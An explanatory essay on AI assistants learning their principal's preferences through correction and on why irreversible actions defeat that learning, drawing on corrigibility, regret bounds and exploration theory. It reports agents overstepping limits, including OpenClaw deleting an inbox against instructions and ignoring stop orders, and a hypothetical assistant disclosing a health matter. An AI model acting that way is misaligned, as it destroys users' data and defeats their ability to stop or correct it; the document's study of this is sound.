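# Irreversible actions and the limits of learning a principal's preferences through correction

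## What does it mean for an assistant to learn preferences by being corrected?

People use an AI assistant to answer questions and to take actions for them, such as sending messages, moving and deleting files, and making bookings and payments. The assistant's principal is the person or organization it acts for and whose preferences it ought to serve. No principal can write down everything they care about before handing over the work, and they have never put much of it into words. The assistant therefore has to infer their preferences from their instructions, their past choices, and how they respond to its mistakes.

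A principal corrects an assistant by telling it that an action was wrong and, where possible, stopping or undoing the action. The principal only has to recognise a mistake on seeing it. Correction works less well for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a letter that has already arrived.

### A family and its assistant

Suppose two parents and their teenage children share a store of photographs, school reports, tax papers and scans of old letters. The mother gives an assistant access to these files and to the family's paper and electronic mail. She asks it to tidy the files and answer any mail that does not need a reply from a person. The principal is the family, though the mother usually speaks for it.

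In the first week the assistant finds forty scans of recipe cards in the late grandmother's handwriting and a typed document with the same recipes. It concludes that the family would want to keep the readable version and deletes the scans. A few days later the father's sister writes to ask whether she can stay in August. The calendar shows the father has medical treatment that month, so the assistant declines kindly and gives the treatment as the reason. The father had not told his sister that he was ill.

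The assistant followed its instructions in both cases, and the facts it relied on were true. The typed recipes did match the cards, and the treatment was in the calendar. Its mistake was about what the family cares about: the handwriting, and the father's say over who knows about his health. A false belief of the assistant about what its principal wants or cares about is a value-inference error. ("Belief" here is shorthand for whatever in the system fixes its guess, and implies nothing about a mind.)

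Other failures can look much the same to the person affected. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to organise his wife's desktop. He reported that it deleted a folder holding some 15 years of family photographs (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1441*). According to the agent's own account, which Futurism quoted from a screenshot, its script mistook the folder for a separate, empty one. That is an error about the contents of a disk, and the agent could have made it even if it had known exactly how much the photographs meant to the family.

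### Repair and teaching

When the mother notices that the scans are gone, she restores them from the bin and tells the assistant to leave alone anything in her mother's handwriting. Restoring the scans is repair, which stops or undoes the current action, and telling the assistant is teaching, which changes what it will do next time. Both are called "correction", and because they often happen together, it is easy to assume that one brings about the other.

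Suppose she restores the scans and does nothing else. The family has lost nothing. But the assistant may not notice that the files are back, or may attribute their return to a fault in the backup software. Either way, it still believes that a typed copy is enough, so it deletes the scans again the next time it tidies. The family can keep restoring the files every month without the assistant ever learning from its mistake.

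The letter to the aunt went wrong in the opposite way. The father finds the reply among the sent messages and tells the assistant never to mention anyone's health outside the household. Even if the assistant learns exactly what he wanted to teach it, the correction doesn't repair the harm, because his sister already knows.

Something similar happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her personal inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act without her approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent began wiping the inbox, continued after she ordered it to stop in two different ways, and stopped only when she ran to the computer and killed the processes. It then apologised and wrote her requirement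 into its memory file as a permanent rule. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the episode more cautiously, as an attempt to delete emails, and attributes it to "compaction", in which the software compresses a long session to make room and can lose instructions. The new rule may prevent a repeat, but it could not restore any messages already deleted.

Davidov recovered his photographs through iCloud with help from Apple's support staff. He could do so because Apple happened to have a copy, and neither the agent nor anything he said to it contributed to the recovery.

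### A correction as evidence

An assistant learns from a correction only if it treats the correction as information about what the principal wants. The modern form of this idea comes from robotics. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm carrying someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm carries the mug too high. The person can see that the mug would break if it slipped, and pushes the arm down.

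Conventional controllers treated such a push as a disturbance, like an accidental knock. The arm gave way but returned to its planned path once the person let go, so the person had to keep pushing until the task was over. The same thing happened with the restored recipe cards, but here it happened within seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, so a push is evidence about the objective the robot should have. Earlier methods had also learned from corrected movements, but mainly to improve the robot's next attempt, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to finish the current task properly.

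Their model scores a movement by a list of measurable features, such as height above the table, distance from the person and speed. Each feature has a weight that expresses how much it matters, and θ denotes all the weights together. The person knows θ, but the robot has only an estimate of it. The model also subtracts a penalty for human effort, so a robot that leaves all the work to the person scores badly.

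The next step is to link pushes to weights. The model assumes that people push roughly sensibly:

P(push | θ) ∝ e^Q

Here Q is the total reward that would follow from the push if θ were the true set of weights. Clumsy pushes can happen, but a push becomes exponentially more likely the better its result. A robot with unlimited computing time could use this formula to weigh every possible θ against every push it had felt. A real arm has to react at once, so Bajcsy and colleagues took a short cut. The robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, treats the bent path as the one the person had in mind, and compares the two:

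new θ = old θ + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets how far a single push moves the estimate. Suppose the heights along the planned path add up to 10, those along the bent path add up to 7, and α is 0.1. The weight on height then changes by 0.1 × (7 − 10), or −0.3. If the weight started at zero, height now counts against a path, and the robot plans a lower route for the rest of the journey. Features that the push didn't change keep their old weights.

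Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried this on a real robot arm. They had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it close to the table and keep it away from a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way when pushed and then resumed its path. Participants used significantly less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot, and its movements came closer to the target. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of how they wanted the task done at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. They did not find the learning robot any easier to predict.

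The researchers had no direct access to what each person privately preferred, so they chose the objectives themselves and showed participants the right path beforehand. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can recover a known objective from pushes, but weaker evidence about how well people's corrections express preferences that nobody has spelled out, such as the family's.

The same arithmetic reveals a difficulty in the recipe card example. Suppose the assistant tracks two features, the number of redundant files and the number of handwritten items it keeps. When the mother restores the forty scans, both numbers go up by forty, so both weights rise equally. The assistant has learned to value clutter as much as the grandmother's handwriting. If the mother later throws out forty duplicate tax forms that the assistant had left in place, the weight on clutter falls back to where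 it began and the weight on handwriting stays up. The assistant needed a second, different correction to tell which feature the mother valued, because the first fit both explanations.

Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that a push may carry information about only some of the weights, and that a robot with many features will probably have to gather more information to work out what the person is correcting. They gave their robot the relevant features in advance. An assistant with no feature for handwriting could learn only the lesson about clutter, however often the mother restored the scans. The researchers also left open how far a lesson should carry over to new tasks. The mother's rule about recipe cards may or may not cover the shopping list the grandmother left in a coat pocket.

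### How current assistants take corrections

Today's assistants run on large language models, and users mostly correct them in sentences. During a session, a correction stays in the text the model reads before each step, so it affects what the model does next. When the session ends, the correction is lost unless the system has saved it. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes users who repeat the same corrections at the start of every session. The usual remedy is a written memory, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, keeps notes on its user's corrections and loads an index of them at the start of later sessions. Its documentation warns that the model treats stored instructions as context and may not follow them. It also warns that an instruction given only in conversation can disappear when the software compacts a long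 session, which is how Yue's instruction was lost.

Some newer designs come closer to treating corrections as evidence. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each memory as a claim about the user together with the evidence for it and the situations it covers. An agent can then give more weight to a preference that the user has confirmed many times than to a passing remark.

Memory of this kind helps. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), agents with a memory needed fewer and fewer turns to satisfy their users over 20 sessions, compared with agents that had none. But an assistant can remember a preference and still not act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 memory systems, and even the best ones acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered. In its opening example, an assistant has a record of a user's peanut allergy but recommends pad thai topped with crushed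 peanuts.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap using corrections that a real user gave coding agents over about two months. Across six models, agents followed 31.6% of the user's preferences when they had no record of them and 42.5% when they could retrieve past corrections from a memory store. Putting all the preferences into the prompt as plain rules raised the figure to 55.0%. Adding explicit criteria for when each rule applied and what counted as breaking it, along with a checker that tested the agent's work against those criteria, raised it to 70.1%. The test covered one person and 19 tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users or tasks. The order of the results fits Vahdat and Vaezipoor's finding that storing a correction is trivial but knowing when and how to apply it is hard. Their own system, which turns corrections into short directives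 and delivers each one at the step where it matters, reached 95% compliance on their benchmark, against 55% for simple retrieval. However, each scenario there began with an empty memory, which is easier to handle than years of accumulated and partly contradictory advice from a family of four.

Users also correct only a small share of what an assistant does. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users interrupt about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. New users tend to approve each step beforehand, while experienced users tend to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

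### The claim under examination

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term intent-aligned for a system that is trying to do what its principal wants. Such a system can still be mistaken about what the principal wants. The family's assistant was intent-aligned both when it deleted the recipe cards and when it wrote to the aunt.

The claim is that an assistant that accepts correction can safely start with imperfect knowledge of its principal's values. It only has to start "close enough", as Christiano put it in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, because the principal will catch its mistakes about those values. Correction teaches the assistant to make fewer of these mistakes, and repairing the early ones limits the harm they do.

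## Why does correction work only when a mistake can be undone?

Suppose an assistant handles ten kinds of task and misunderstands one thing about each. It makes each mistake once, its principal corrects it, and it never makes that mistake again. Few real assistants learn this well. Even with this assistant, the principal has to repair ten mistakes, or accept ten permanent losses if nobody can undo them.

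Faster learning would not help, because a correction comes after a mistake and this assistant already needs only one correction per lesson. A slower assistant that needed three would make thirty mistakes instead of ten, and one that could apply a lesson from one kind of task to another might make only six or seven. The speed of learning therefore affects the number of mistakes, but the harm from each one depends on whether someone can undo it. The family can restore ten deleted folders in less than an hour, at five minutes each, but after ten disclosures like the one to the aunt, ten people know things that the family wanted to keep private, even if the assistant is perfectly discreet from then on.

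### The low-stakes setting

Christiano made this idea precise in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. They care instead about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The definition excludes situations where the system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, because people could then no longer retrain it.

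In a low-stakes setting, nobody has to foresee every situation the system will meet. If the family starts to receive an unfamiliar kind of letter, the assistant may answer badly until its developers train it on those letters. The bad answers in the meantime do little harm, because in this setting a few mistakes don't matter much.

The formal version describes a system that makes T decisions, one after another. For each decision t and each possible output y, U_t(y) is the utility to be expected if the system outputs y now and behaves exactly as it should from then on. Two more quantities are needed:

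- ρ (rho) is the largest difference that the choice of output can make to U_t at any single decision.
- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. What happens at decision t can influence the system's behaviour from decision t + k onwards.

The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as it should, to the order of

ρ × k × √T

This total loss is a form of regret, which in learning theory means how much worse a learner does in total than a reference policy. "Of the order of" means the formula omits a constant factor, which is set to 1 in the examples below.

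Reversibility affects the formula through ρ. U_t is calculated as if the system behaves perfectly after the current decision, which includes making every worthwhile repair. If the assistant deletes the recipe cards while copies remain in the bin, the best continuation restores them, and the deletion wastes a few minutes. If the bin is empty, even the best continuation leaves the family without the cards, and their full value counts towards ρ.

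The table shows what the formula gives for a delay of ten decisions.

| Largest loss from one decision (ρ) | Number of decisions (T) | Total loss | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 |
| $50 | 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0.50 |
| $5 million | 10,000 | $5 billion | $500,000 |
| $5 million | 100 trillion | $500 trillion | $5 |

If ρ is $50, the average loss per decision is modest and shrinks as the system makes more decisions, because √T grows more slowly than T. If ρ is $5 million, the same formula allows a loss of $5 billion over 10,000 decisions, so meeting the target would not be reassuring. The average falls to $5 only after 100 trillion decisions, when the total loss exceeds the world's yearly income. Christiano therefore considers the target meaningful only when ρ × k, the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything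 at stake.

The delay can also be much longer than it looks. If one family's assistant stores and obeys a correction, the correction may take effect at the next decision. But suppose a million people use the same model for one decision a day each, and its developer retrains it once a month. Then k is about 30 million decisions, and a misunderstanding that costs $50 per decision adds up to $1.5 billion before the first retraining.

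### The step that lacks a proof

Christiano's argument that training can reach this target has two steps. The first divides the total loss among the individual decisions. Suppose perfect behaviour from the start would be worth $1,000 to the family. The first decision is slightly wrong and lowers the best attainable result to $980. The second is right. The third lowers the best attainable result to $950. The separate losses of $20, $0 and $30 add up to the total loss of $50 because each U_t is calculated with earlier damage fixed and later behaviour perfect. A system that learns to lose little on each decision as it arises will therefore lose little overall.

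The second step is whether the system learns quickly enough. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced its error. For convex problems, where the error forms a bowl and every downhill path leads to the bottom, mathematicians have proved that total regret grows no faster than √T. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) gives the equivalent result for average regret, which falls in proportion to 1/√T, and notes that no method can guarantee a faster rate.

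The proof does not cover neural networks, because their error functions are not bowl-shaped. Christiano acknowledged this but argued that it was still reasonable to expect a similar bound. He reasoned that if gradient descent fails to find the best possible network, the failure handicaps the well-behaved comparison system as much as the real one. He added that any satisfactory alignment method must show that a well-behaved network is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one. The experiments he knew of were consistent with his view, and he said he would revise it if later ones were not.

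*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a √T regret bound for one family of neural networks. These networks must stay close to their random starting values, and their required width grows with at least the 24th power of the number of examples they must be able to fit. For ten examples, that factor alone is 10²⁴. The theorem shows that such a bound is possible without convexity, but it doesn't apply to the networks behind real assistants.

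Recent experiments give some reason for doubt. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small language models on eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, to see how efficiently it could still learn. Every model eventually got worse at this. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest models, but only after the seventh in one with 83 million parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary. The researchers concluded that greater size delays the decline but probably can't prevent it by itself.

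Their largest model had 314 million such parameters, far fewer than current assistants, and they switched the training language abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks keep their ability to learn much longer when tasks change gradually. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a decline in models trained on a constant mixture of languages. If large assistants lose this ability too, each correction will take more training to take effect, and the formula will underestimate the losses.

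A developer might try to create a low-stakes setting deliberately. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then delivers something like a research paper, and staff reset the data centre. Training continues throughout to keep the error rate low. The researchers write that this part of their argument fails when even a few errors can cause great harm, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. The family's assistant has no such enclosure, since its letters go to real relatives.

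### Heaven or Hell

A single choice can defeat learning if its consequences last forever. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described an agent whose first action is either 0 or 1. In one possible world, action 0 brings a reward of 1 at every later step and action 1 brings nothing. In the other world, the results are reversed. An agent that knows which world it is in collects T points over T steps. An agent that doesn't know must choose without evidence, and either action earns nothing in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin gives it T/2 points on average in either world, so it falls short by an average of half a point per step, however long it continues.

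In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can learn which option is right only by choosing one, and by then it can't change its choice. Even if the principal gives a clear and accurate correction, such as "that was the wrong one", the agent can no longer use it.

In practice, an assistant can often inspect a file before deleting it, already knows a good deal about what people tend to value, and may be able to ask someone or do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, examined how far doing nothing can help. In their model, an agent meets a series of situations and chooses each time whether to act or abstain. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows only that acting earns a positive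 reward in the most familiar situation and that similar situations have similar results.

Caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts the first time to see what happens can have an infinite expected loss from that one trial. Many standard learning methods start this way, by trying every option once.

They also proved that no method can guarantee that the average loss shrinks to zero if every situation the agent meets is far from anything familiar. Acting might earn 1 every time, or it might be disastrous, and the agent can't find out which by abstaining. If it acts, it risks the disaster, but if it never acts, it may give up a point in every round. When the situations instead come independently from one fixed distribution, a method by Liaw and Plaut does guarantee that the average loss shrinks to zero, by acting only where the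 loss from a mistake is limited.

### The assumption that every error is recoverable

Most learning theory avoids these difficulties by assuming that a learner can recover from any error. The learner can then try everything, since later success will make up for early failure. In the simplest models, where actions don't affect what happens next, theorists only need to assume that no single action can do more than a fixed amount of harm. When actions have lasting effects, they usually also assume either that someone returns the learner to its starting point at regular intervals, as in a computer game, or that the learner can get from any state to any other by its own actions.

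Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, show how much depends on the second assumption. They define the diameter D of an environment as the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the quickest route, for whichever pair of states is furthest apart. In an environment with S states, A possible actions in each state, and rewards between 0 and 1, their learning method has a regret of at most roughly

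D × S × √(A × T)

The diameter D appears because a learner that tries a bad action may end up in a bad part of the environment and need about D steps to get back, losing up to one point per step. D therefore plays much the same role as ρ in Christiano's formula.

With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives a regret of about 4.5 million points out of a possible 100 million when the diameter is 10. When the diameter is 1,000, it gives 447 million, which is more than the learner could lose, so it guarantees nothing. If any state has no way back, the diameter is infinite.

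Learning theorists call a state a trap if the learner can't reach good outcomes from it, whatever it does next. Traps exist wherever things can break. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that most physical systems would break before a learner had explored them to any reasonable extent. The assumption that errors are recoverable is accurate for board games and simulations, where much of the research on learning by trial and error takes place. Developers can let an assistant make its early mistakes in a simulation, but Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet situations in the real world that its training didn't include.

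An assistant can meet the usual standard of success and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Theorists generally want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss falls towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that this standard permits any number of mistakes, however serious, as long as the average falls. Suppose an assistant's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1/2 at its second decision, 1/3 at its third, and 1/t at decision t. By the 10,000th decision the risk is only 0.01%, and the average risk over all decisions so far is below 0.1%. But the chance of getting that far without a catastrophe is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1 in 10,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore set the much stricter goal of bringing the total risk towards zero.

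Under other definitions, a ruined agent can still count as successful. These definitions compare the agent at each step with an ideal agent in the same position, including any damage the first agent has already done. In Hell no action earns any reward, so an agent there does as well as any agent could. Hutter defended a measure of this kind as fairer because it counts the fatal choice as one wrong decision and doesn't penalize the agent too heavily for a choice it had no information to guide.

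That is a reasonable way to evaluate a learner, but it leaves out losses the principal can't undo. If the assistant permanently deletes the family's recipe cards and then looks after the remaining files perfectly, its later record is flawless by this measure even though the cards are gone. Christiano's low-stakes target counts the loss because it compares the system with one that acted well from the start.

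### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even the lenient standard, "asymptotic optimality", is dangerous to meet. An agent meets it if, in any environment a computer program could describe, its behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible given the situation it is in by then, so an agent that ruined itself early on can still qualify. The theorem applies only if the real environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent that had found one could stop looking for anything better.

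The first part of the proof shows that such an agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action ten times with poor results and will never try it again, although it continues to have the opportunity. Its experience is also consistent with a world identical to the real one except that the eleventh attempt brings maximal rewards forever. In that world the agent would see the same things and make the same choices, so it would never get those rewards. It would therefore not be optimal in one of the environments that the definition covers. So it has to make the eleventh attempt, and by the same reasoning the twelfth and every later one.

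The second part is arithmetic. Suppose an agent keeps encountering opportunities to destroy itself, and a certain course of action carries at least a 1% risk of self-destruction each time. The agent's chance of surviving 500 such opportunities is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the number grows. The agent can escape eventual destruction only if the opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has lost much of its ordinary power to act. With probability 1, then, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated.

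The proof applies to any event, not only destruction. If such an agent continues to have recognisable opportunities to cause an event, such as the loss of a family's only photographs, it will eventually do so.

One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. A child who insisted on testing every such idea would soon die in one of the tests.

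The theorem is about idealised agents with unlimited time, and it doesn't predict when disaster will happen. It also doesn't apply to agents that are willing to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives either 0 forever or 1 from some unknown moment on. The agent initially sees a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward. Trying it once at the beginning is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5 for never trying. If it fails at step 100, the chance that it will never give a reward rises to 99%, and another trial is worth at most about 0.46. A sensible agent then stops trying and accepts a small chance of being wrong forever.

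To discover every preference of its principal through correction, an assistant would have to make every kind of mistake it couldn't foresee, including irreversible ones. If it holds back, some of its errors about what the principal values may last because no action reveals them. Cohen and colleagues propose that a trusted mentor explore on the agent's behalf.

### Harm in steps too small to correct

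Christiano proposed the low-stakes setting as a simplified problem to solve first, and did not expect it to hold in practice. He also warned that low stakes don't guarantee safety. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change to its infrastructure or government would take thousands of small steps over thousands of days. No single AI decision could do much damage there. But if people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still get worse through thousands of steps that nobody recognised as mistakes.

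His formula doesn't cover this case, because the argument for it assumes a perfect objective, one that gives every decision its true score. A principal who cannot see that a decision was bad does not correct it, and the assistant has no reason to change. Suppose the family's assistant chooses their insurance, phone contract and electricity supplier, and each choice is $5 worse than it should be, but nobody notices. The loss is $50,000 over 10,000 such decisions, the same as in the first row of the table. Over a million decisions it is $5 million, ten times the figure in the second row, because the average loss per decision never falls without correction.

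Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own proposal. Their checks might miss errors that are harmful only in combination, and they expect that other methods may be needed to catch these. The family could switch electricity supplier in an afternoon, but has no reason to while the bill looks normal.

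## What makes an action irreversible?

Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out which actions lead from a starting state to a goal. Researchers in this field call an action reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the state that existed before it. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, give an exact definition for STRIPS, a simple language for describing planning problems. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and it changes the state by removing some facts and adding others:

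new state = (old state − removed facts) + added facts

Suppose the family's assistant moves a folder to the bin. This removes the fact that the folder is among the documents and adds the fact that it is in the bin. Restoring the folder undoes both changes and returns the state to exactly what it was, so the move was reversible.

Reversing an action can fail even when each change is easy to undo. Suppose the assistant marks all 500 messages in the mother's inbox as read, including 12 that she had left unread as reminders. Anyone can mark a message as unread again, but the inbox would look the same if she had left a different 12 unread, or none, so it doesn't show which messages to change. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, explain that when an action overwrites a fact regardless of its earlier value, different starting states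 can lead to the same result, and no single procedure can restore all of them. The assistant could have restored the inbox if it had saved a list of the 12 messages first.

### Restored in which respects, by whom, at what cost and by when

Taken literally, the planning definition makes every action irreversible. If the state includes the time, no later action can restore it, and even restoring a folder wears the disk a little. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon when he could have worked, and who can never get that afternoon back. Planners avoid this result only by leaving the time and the disk wear out of the state.

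With unlimited time, energy and money, people could in principle undo the effects of any change, so nothing would count as irreversible. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, reject both this extreme and its opposite, because a definition that covers every change or none can't guide a decision. A usable definition has to specify what must be restored, who can restore it, how much they can spend and how long they have.

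Suppose the teenage daughter keeps her art coursework in a folder on her school's computer system, and the assistant deletes it while tidying. The system keeps deleted folders for 30 days, and only a school administrator can restore them. The administrator can recover all the files, but not her teacher's comments on them. The deletion is therefore reversible if only the files matter, but not if the comments matter too. Somebody has to decide which facts belong in the state before planning software can classify the deletion as reversible or irreversible.

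The answer also depends on whose actions count. Neither the assistant nor the daughter can restore the folder, so the deletion is irreversible if only their actions count, but reversible if the administrator's count too. Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a particular party. A change is irreversible for that party if its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer, the party cannot undo them or acquire the means to do so, and they include the loss of something that the party has reason to think has no substitute. (The definition also covers the creation of something new, such as nuclear waste.) A citizen may be unable to reverse a law that the government could repeal. Tanzania's government leased land to foreign investors for 99 years. The country may outlast such a lease, but the small farmers who used the land will not. The daughter is better placed than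 the farmers because she can write to the administrator, but people who notice a mistake often can't repair it themselves.

Canonaco and colleagues add a budget, k, and ask whether someone can undo an action at a cost of at most k. In their example, an agent shops online for a user. Every step costs 1, except returning an item that has already shipped, which costs 10. To undo an order, the agent must get back to the point where the item was in the cart but not yet ordered. If the item has not shipped, the agent cancels the order, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of canceling, and the total is 12. But the item may become unavailable before the agent gets it into the cart, forcing the agent to search again. If every attempt has a real chance of success, the agent will eventually undo the order,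 but no budget is large enough to guarantee it.

The cost of reversing an action depends on what has to be restored. A shopper who only wants a refund, for example, can cancel or return the order for at most 10, and doesn't need the item back in the cart.

Canonaco and colleagues also examined 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found a possible way back for 900 of them. For 383 of the 900, they could set an upper limit on the cost of going back. For another 506, the way back was certain to work eventually but had no such limit. Because 504 of these 506 came from a single type of problem, the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

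The administrator has to restore the coursework files within 30 days, and the daughter needs them before her deadline. If the deadline is a week away and the administrator takes ten days to reply, the files come back too late. If nobody notices the deletion until the 31st day, they can't be recovered. The deletion becomes irreversible after a month even if nobody does anything in between, so even an accurate correction has to come early enough.

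Climate scientists sometimes state the time scale. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) quote the definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth assessment, which calls a change irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. They reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the idea, and about three-quarters didn't define it. Two influential ones distinguished a "political" horizon of decades from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The melting of an ice sheet could be irreversible over decades but reversible over the longer horizon.

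An action is irreversible if no available step can restore what mattered in time and with bearable expense and effort. An assistant can look up a recovery period or a cancellation fee, but finding out what mattered is harder.

### The bucket of water

In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagined a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool, and the fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

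Whether a robot can undo spilling a bucket of water depends on what people care about, even if the physical action is the same each time. If they care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can refill the bucket from a pool. If someone carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. If the water is from the last bath someone's husband took before he died, no refill can replace it.

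Armstrong concluded that no measure of irreversibility can work without some information about human preferences. He also considered a robot that avoids the bucket as a precaution. Avoiding every possible loss doesn't work as a general rule, because almost any action causes a large and permanent loss by some conceivable standard, so the robot would do nothing.

This makes learning by correction circular. An assistant can safely learn its principal's preferences from its mistakes if those mistakes are reversible, but it must already know some of those preferences to judge which mistakes are reversible. The assistant deleted the recipe scans because it believed the typed copy was enough. If it had first checked whether the deletion was reversible, the same belief would have led it to conclude wrongly that it was, even with no copy of the scans in the bin, because the typed text was still there.

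Several people who replied to Armstrong tried to avoid this circularity. Donald Hobson proposed judging the spill by its physical consequences. If someone is about to pour the water into a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are wrong, a robot can predict the explosion without knowing what anybody wants. Michael Cohen proposed considering how hard the contents would be to recreate, across the many different goals they might serve. Both proposals can protect the industrial water but not the bathwater, which no machine depends on and which is useless for almost every other goal.

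The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna accepted that a measure of a robot's impact might need some information about preferences, as long as it needed less than learning all of a person's values would. She added that the robot could infer some of this information from the state of the world before it acts. Armstrong agreed that such methods need some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as a low impact.

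The circularity is therefore limited. If the assistant moves a file to another folder and then moves it back unaltered, it has restored every part of the file, so it doesn't matter which parts the family cares about. Preferences become relevant when the restored version is missing something, such as the handwriting or the teacher's comments. Even then, the assistant only has to recognise that the handwriting might matter to someone, not how much the family values it compared with disk space.

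Much of this is common knowledge, since many people keep old letters and wedding rings for reasons unrelated to their use. But no one could tell from general knowledge that a chipped mug was a friend's last present. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that outsiders may never know whether a repair is enough.

### Physical loss and things with no substitute

In other fields too, "irreversible" often combines a description with a judgement. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and says whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Buhr and colleagues found that physicists use the term neutrally, while environmental researchers usually also imply that the change is undesirable.

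An object can be permanently destroyed without anyone losing anything irreplaceable. Nobody can unburn a $20 note, but another is just as good. If a grandmother's handwritten recipe cards burned, her family could still cook every dish from a typed copy, but they would have lost her handwriting.

People can rebuild an object without recovering what they valued in it. Sunstein discusses the view that an artificial watercourse cannot replace a wild river if people valued the river for its origins and history. Pols and Romijn make a similar point about the Eiffel Tower. Engineers could rebuild it, but some people value the original tower in particular.

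Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible environmental harm often mean the loss of something unique that money can't make up for. He adds that a unique thing need not be infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect an endangered species, and they limit what they will do even for their friends.

His other conception of irreversibility concerns option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. He takes his main example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. Suppose logging would earn $2 million. The forest has a 30% chance of being worth $5 million as a reserve and a 70% chance of being worth nothing as one, and the authorities will know which in a year. Preserving it permanently is worth $1.5 million on average, so logging looks better. But if the authorities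 wait a year, they can use what they learn to choose, which they can't do if they log at once. Waiting is worth 0.3 × $5 million + 0.7 × $2 million, or $2.9 million, on average. That is $0.9 million more than logging now, so they should be willing to pay up to that much to postpone the decision.

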